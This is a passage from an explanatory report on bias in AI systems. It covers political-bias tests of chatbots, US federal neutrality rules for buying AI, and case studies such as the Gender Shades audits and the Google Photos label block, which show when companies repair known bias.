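Chatbot 1 flatters everyone equally. Chatbot 2 gives good answers but helps one side more, which someone who saw only one answer couldn't detect. A developer that trained its model to do well on one of these tests might therefore leave a fault uncorrected that the other test would reveal.

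Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy. If one user asks for research supporting a claim and another asks for research against it, accurate answers will be unequal whenever the evidence is stronger on one side. Anthropic wants Claude to remain accurate on every topic, but a grader that checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides could mark down a model for reporting the research correctly.

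Neither company says what score is good enough. OpenAI's example answers, written to illustrate objectivity, didn't get a perfect score of zero. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and has released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat or improve the test. It has reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025. All the models in the two 2025 tests now have successors, so the scores are out of date, but the disagreement about method remains.

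Users' opinions are another measure of bias. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular chatbots. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral position, which more users trusted. A user may mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, so these perceptions don't prove slant, but they are harder to dismiss when members of both parties share them.

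Changing the system prompt is a quick way to fix bias, but the fix may not reach everyone who uses the model. Anthropic's system prompt applies on its own platform, while businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values. People using those products could encounter a bias that Anthropic has corrected in its own chatbot.

### The neutrality rules for American government purchases

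The US government requires the LLMs it buys to be politically neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it must be a nonpartisan tool, and that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

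In December 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required them to put the principles into new contracts for LLMs and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must provide at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

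The rules reached individual contracts in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a clause that imposes nearly a full duty of repair. The contractor must test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", so the clause covers stereotypes as well as politics. If the government finds a material and systematic bias, the contractor must promptly fix it at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or end the contract. The department requires its buyers to set minimum accuracy levels, but the clause sets no maximum level of bias.

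The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, took longer. In its March draft, the GSA asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the principles, but in its June draft it required them to "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The June draft would also have let the government test models without notice, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose in advance. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of that draft, including the neutrality principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

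GSA issued its clause around 1 October, before completing a formal rule. The clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The next day, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language that they can adapt to the risk of each purchase, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

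The case for these rules is that a government should not pay for a tool that quietly steers officials or the public towards one side. The rules govern what agencies buy and leave private customers free to choose. They mostly call for disclosure and don't prescribe how to train a model. The principle of historical accuracy would have given an agency clear grounds to complain about mistakes like those in Gemini's historical pictures, and the December guidance encourages agencies to seek similar information about image generators.

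Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim but doubts that the guidance can achieve it. Vendors may evaluate themselves, the guidance doesn't say how detailed their documents must be, and users' complaints may go only to the vendor. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most major developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation and others had told the government that Grok produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points, but the administration kept expanding its use of Grok.

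These are strong objections, especially the one about Grok, because other vendors will not worry about a rule that the government doesn't enforce against an obvious case. Hickok's argument that LLMs have no mechanism for determining facts is less convincing, because a buyer can check whether a model's answers are accurate without knowing how it produces them.

A harder problem is that the government both defines neutrality and judges whether a vendor has achieved it. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is a political judgement. The December guidance and the June draft left out the example, but an official could still treat an answer as biased because it contradicts the administration. Secret benchmarks would make this harder to detect, though they would also stop vendors from training models to pass them. The government could publish its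 marking rules and some sample questions, and keep only the rest secret.

A standard also needs a limit on how much bias is acceptable. None of the six models scored 100% on Anthropic's test, so a requirement to "ensure" neutrality, read literally, might exclude all of them. In practice, officials would decide case by case which failures mattered.

### What a developer owes when it can't foresee the use

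Unlike the Department of Energy, which knows what it wants a model for, the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know how all its customers will use it. Customers may use the same model to write adverts, rank job applicants or summarise patients' records.

Raman and colleagues conclude that such a developer should mainly have duties to test and disclose, not a general duty to remove bias. A rule that selection rates must be within 80% of each other makes sense for a hiring tool but not for a model with no fixed purpose. Researchers also don't yet understand how biases in a model carry over when a customer trains it further. Removing a bias can also remove a useful ability. For example, a model that can't produce racist language may be unable to find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house.

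They would have developers study how their design choices affect bias and disclose which organisations use their models and for what. Deployers would test the system in its real setting and disclose which groups their users belong to, what those users do with it and how it adapts to individuals. Sensitive details would go only to auditors or regulators. Developers would still have to deal with clear and egregious faults, such as data in which every picture of a group is offensive.

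Raman and colleagues recommend combining tests done before and after release, with artificial and real data, and by both the developer and outsiders. A developer that runs BBQ before releasing a model is doing an internal test on artificial data. OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations used real data after release, but it was also internal. Outsiders rarely have the access they would need to do a similar analysis.

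Marin-Llobet and colleagues want more than disclosure. Independent auditors would test models for open and hidden bias with a shared set of measures, and a public registry would show whether each new model was better or worse than the last. They propose four ways to give the registry force, each borrowed from another industry:

- New models could not be more biased than earlier ones, just as new refrigerators must meet efficiency standards that tighten over time.
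- Regulators could bar a highly biased model from high-stakes uses, as they limit some medicines for vulnerable patients.
- Developers could pay a tax that rises with a model's bias and its sales or use.
- Developers and the organisations that use their models could share liability, with a larger share for a developer that hid a bias.

The argument from context is a serious problem for the tax, which needs a single figure for a model's bias. Suppose Model A has an 8-point gap between groups in hiring tests and none in medical tests, while Model B has a 4-point gap in each. Both average 4 points, so they might be taxed at the same rate, but a hospital should prefer Model A and an employer Model B. The registry would be useful to both the hospital and the employer if it kept the results separate.

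The rule against growing bias can be applied without first agreeing on an acceptable level. But if each developer's new model were compared only with its own last one, a company with a gap of 20 points could release a model with a gap of 19, while a rival with a gap of 2 could not release one with a gap of 3. A common limit would be fairer, but it would require deciding what level is acceptable, which the European standard on managing bias hasn't settled either.

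The evidence of hidden bias weakens the case for delaying repair until the context of use is known. Courts and employers probably should never treat the same statement differently because of the speaker's dialect. Exceptions, such as software that teaches Standard American English, are few enough that a developer can treat the difference as a fault by default and let a customer justify an exception. Raman and colleagues already accept a duty to fix egregious faults, and recommending harsher sentences for speakers of one dialect seems to be one.

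Disclosure alone may also change little. New York City's hiring audits show that an employer can publish a large disparity and continue as before. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, though they expect publicity and competition to prompt some fixes.

Shared liability would give developers a stronger reason to act, but if a developer pays more only when it hides a bias it has found, its safest course may be not to look. Independent tests for the registry would prevent it from staying ignorant, because it would learn of the bias along with everyone else. If the developer then warned its customers, an employer that ignored the warning could fairly bear more of the liability.

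The registry would work better with the disclosures that Raman and colleagues want. It could show that a model marks down speakers of a dialect, but warning the courts, clinics or employers that use the model would also require a record of its customers.

A customer can also supply the context that the developer lacks. The Department of Energy's clause lets the government report bias it finds when using a model and requires the contractor to fix it. A small employer that finds the same bias may not have the bargaining power to get such a clause, so the law would have to provide an equivalent right.

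## Why companies repair or delay: public audits and accounts from practitioners

Chatbot developers mostly decide for themselves what to test and what to publish. In 2017 two outside researchers tested commercial face analysis software, told the companies privately what they had found, and then named them publicly. A second test followed the next year. Together the two tests are the closest thing to an experiment on what makes a company repair a known bias.

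### Three vendors named, two not

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The software classifies the face in a photograph as a man's or a woman's. Most existing collections of test photographs consisted largely of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from pictures of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

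The products were right for 88% to 94% of the faces overall, but they were wrong between a fifth and a third of the time for women with darker skin, who made up about 270 of the people in the collection. The error rate for men with lighter skin never exceeded 0.8%.

The researchers followed a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and allows time for a repair before publishing. They sent the companies the paper, with the company names left out, on 19 December 2017. The New York Times published the names on 9 February 2018. In August 2018, for *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the three companies' then-current products and those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

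| Vendor | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

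IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. None had to give up accuracy elsewhere. Each product's overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the products had been doing so badly on one group. Since all three companies did this within about six months, technical difficulty was probably not what had held them back.

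### How far publicity explains the repairs

IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, and Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing. This is better evidence that the audit prompted the changes than the comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which has several weaknesses.

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they improved. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, its fall to 31.4% would have been larger than IBM's. The researchers picked Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit, and Amazon because of reports that it was promoting its software to the police, so the two companies were not a random sample. A commentary in Communications of the ACM warns that the retest does not prove that the audit caused the repairs, though it does show that companies can reduce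 such bias.

Even if the audit prompted the repairs, publicity may not have been the reason. The three companies learned privately that their products had a fault and knew that the public would soon hear of it. IBM released its new version two weeks after the newspaper article, so its engineers had almost certainly started work before the article appeared. They may have been responding to the information, to the approaching publication, or to both. Information can achieve little when no publication date is approaching, as the Home Office's slow handling of its draft findings suggests. Kairos, which knew of the audit but was not named in it, still had a high error rate six months after publication.

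Later writers tend to leave out these cautions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says that exposing the gap pressured companies to act, and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites the same case as evidence that public audits "have prompted improvements in systems". Researchers still rely on this example from 2018, which suggests that people rarely retest products after an audit.

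The retest also showed why a vendor's account of its repair needs checking. IBM had built a copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Customers might see the lower rate if they discard all less confident answers, but they would see a rate closer to 17.0% if they use every answer.

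The repair covered only the task of guessing a person's sex, while police software matches faces to a database. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested almost 200 matching algorithms, covering most of the industry. According to MIT Technology Review, most of the systems that compare one photograph with another produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, sometimes 10 or even 100 times as many. In searches of a whole database, African American women had the highest false positive rates. A vendor can fix what an auditor measured and leave a more dangerous fault in a related product. Even the right repair helps nobody until the deployer installs it, as the British case showed.

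### What the vendors withdrew

When the American Civil Liberties Union published a critical test of Amazon's face recognition software in 2018, the company replied that life would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. But in June 2020, during the protests against racism in the United States, Amazon stopped police use of the software for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police until Congress passed a law on it. IBM shut down its service and left the market.

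These steps went much further than the repairs of 2018, but they coincided with a change in the political climate that month, not a change in error rates. The audit may have contributed indirectly, since civil rights groups, members of Congress and Amazon shareholders had used it in letters and campaigns in the meantime. The police can also still buy from other companies after three well-known ones withdraw.

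### The label that Google Photos lost

A company can also remove the output that reveals a bias and leave the model largely unchanged. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the new Google Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and promised to fix the problem. In 2018 the company confirmed to Wired, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces, that it was still blocking "gorilla", along with "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

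*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reported that the block was still in place eight years after the error. The newspaper loaded 44 pictures into several photo apps. Google's app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the collection contained all of them. Apple's app also failed to find most primates. Google's separate image search tool did not name a gorilla either, but it returned photographs of other gorillas, so the technology could evidently recognise the animal. No newer test appears to be public, and it is not known whether the block remains in 2026.

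Google said the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's ethical AI team and has since left the company, supported removing it, at least for a time, because people seldom need to search for gorillas and the insult is severe. Removing the label seems right as an emergency measure, and it counts as remediation because it stopped the harm that Alciné had reported.

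Blocking the word is harder to defend as a permanent answer. Two former employees told the newspaper that the error arose because the training data had too few photographs of Black people. The block doesn't correct that, and a model that recognizes darker-skinned faces poorly may fail in other, less noticeable ways. The block also prevents outsiders from finding out whether Google has fixed the cause. Google says it has improved the technology with more diverse images. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, thought that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell primates from people, but that the companies feared for their reputations.

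The fear is understandable. If the app labels 10 billion pictures of people and makes this mistake once in a billion, ten people would still see it, and any of them could post it. Without an agreed error rate at which the label would be safe to restore, the company's safest choice is never to restore it.

Google acted differently when it found a similar fault before a launch. A person familiar with the matter told The New York Times that Google's Nest security camera had mistaken some Black people for animals in internal tests, and that the company rushed to fix the fault before customers had the product. Repairs like this usually leave no public trace, and *Can AI be Auditable?* makes the same point about thorough testing before release. The known cases therefore probably make companies look worse at repair than they are, although they also leave out faults that nobody looked for.

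### What practitioners say about delay

Four studies asked people who build AI systems about their work on fairness. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023).

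The samples are small and consist of people willing to talk about fairness, who probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The 2019 and 2022 studies share two authors, so their agreement is not entirely independent. More importantly, none of the four studies followed a measured bias from report to repair. They are better evidence of why teams struggle to look for bias than of why companies leave known bias in place.

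**Lack of a clear measure of success** is among the better supported causes of delay. Most of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed had no fairness measure to track their progress, and the practitioners in the 2022 study had trouble deciding which measures to use and which groups to compare. Amsterdam's officials had the same trouble judging their pilot without a maximum gap. Gender Shades supplied a test, a group and a number to bring down, which such teams lack, and this may explain its effect as much as the embarrassment does.

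Missing demographic data is also a well-supported reason for delay. Practitioners in both studies described difficulty getting data that would let them compare groups, and New York City's published hiring audits confirm the problem, since most had the same gap. But missing data can't explain why a company ignores a bias that someone has already measured. At that stage, the lack of data mainly makes it harder to build a repair and check that it worked.

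Collecting the data in a hurry can also cause new harm. After the audit, IBM built a face recognition data set from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in one. In 2019, contractors Google had hired to scan more dark-skinned faces reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

Several people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues described fairness work that nobody officially owned. Employees did it on top of their normal jobs, and their companies tended to act when customers, the press or regulators pushed them. This account is plausible, but having a clear owner is evidently not enough to ensure a response. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 harmful events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. In 45% of the events, the same organisation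 had developed and deployed the system, so its ownership was clear. Among events with a recorded response, that share was only 33%. The database is far from a representative sample, and a response does not necessarily mean that the system was repaired, but the figures do not suggest that a single identifiable owner is more likely to respond to a harm.

The evidence on rewards is weaker. Practitioners in the 2022 study said that business pressures led their teams to put paying customers ahead of marginalised groups and to release products widely. In one example, former Google employees told The New York Times that the company missed the gorilla error because it had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch. These are employees' explanations of their own companies' choices, and no one appears to have compared teams that were rewarded differently. Competition between vendors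 can also encourage repair. Raji and Buolamwini argue that the audit, by naming several rivals at once, gave each a reason not to be the last to improve.

The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed often regarded the questions in ethics guidelines as someone else's to answer. Modern software combines parts from many suppliers, and the engineers tended to place responsibility with whoever came before or after them in the chain. Companies have publicly taken the same view. Richards and colleagues recount that when a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model to suit their practice. Workday likewise says that its customers control every hiring decision. Of the five causes, this one has the most support from outside the interviews and is the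 most directly relevant to known bias, because a measured fault can remain while each organisation waits for another to fix it.

Legal privilege can delay repairs by keeping bias tests from the engineers. This reason came up in the Workday case, but these accounts hardly mention it.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

People outside the companies are less inclined to pass responsibility down the chain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could change their answers (the Delphi method). They considered 24 risks, including discrimination, and rated several kinds of organisation and person from 1 (not at all responsible for addressing the risk) to 5 (primarily responsible).

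For nearly all the risks, the experts typically rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, and of governments, regulators and standards bodies, at 4 or 5. They typically gave members of the public affected by AI decisions a 2 or 3, though they judged this group and AI users to be the most exposed to harm. One expert wrote that giving the affected public responsibility "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

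These results cover AI risks in general, from cyberattacks to environmental damage, so they are only a rough guide to who should repair a biased hiring tool. The rating also combines an organisation's obligation to lead, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. For a known bias, these can point to different organisations, as they did with the British police software.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The organisations best placed to act are therefore under pressure not to. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability reduce this problem in aviation and medicine, but the researchers consider such mechanisms new or absent in AI. Their account fits Amazon and Kairos, which had no pressing reason to match their competitors until someone tested them. It fits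 Microsoft and Megvii less well, since they cut most of their errors though no law required it.

### How often companies repair a reported bias

Nobody appears to have counted how often organisations repair a reported bias. The closest studies use databases of AI incidents, which cover harms of every kind, from car crashes to faked videos, and their results vary widely depending on what counts as a response.

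Richards and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database recorded responses to 48 of its 962 incidents, or 5%. They read the reports and found that only five were official statements a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. Most of the rest quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, or described what victims and legislators had done. The five official statements expressed a wish to learn but didn't say what the company would do differently. One was Google's first comment on Gemini's historical pictures. Google published a fuller explanation within days, so the database misses some of what companies say.

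Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to search 9,705 entries from three databases for actions taken in response to AI failures. It found at least one action in 6,902 entries (71%). The actions include court rulings, fines, apologies, promises and denials, and the researchers did not check whether anybody carried them out. They also used only one article per entry, usually the first, so a repair that a company made six months later would generally not appear in the data.

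*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with disclosures by the organisations that provided or deployed the systems. This comparison can show whether companies admit to the kinds of harm their products cause, but not whether they repair those products.

Within these records, some organisations did more when someone could force them to. Detroit's police changed their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month. Two incidents can't establish a rule, but if the pattern is real, it makes repair less likely, because the people harmed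 by a biased system are mostly individuals who don't know one another.

Counting repairs would require, for each bias, an initial measurement, the date someone reported it to an organisation able to act, and a later retest by the same method. Few cases have all three, and their results differ. Microsoft and Megvii nearly closed their gaps, and IBM halved its error rate for the worst-off group. The advertising tool that Meta modified in 2019 stayed biased, according to the audit that Imana and colleagues cite. Researchers chose to run these retests, and nothing obliged the companies to show that their repairs had worked.
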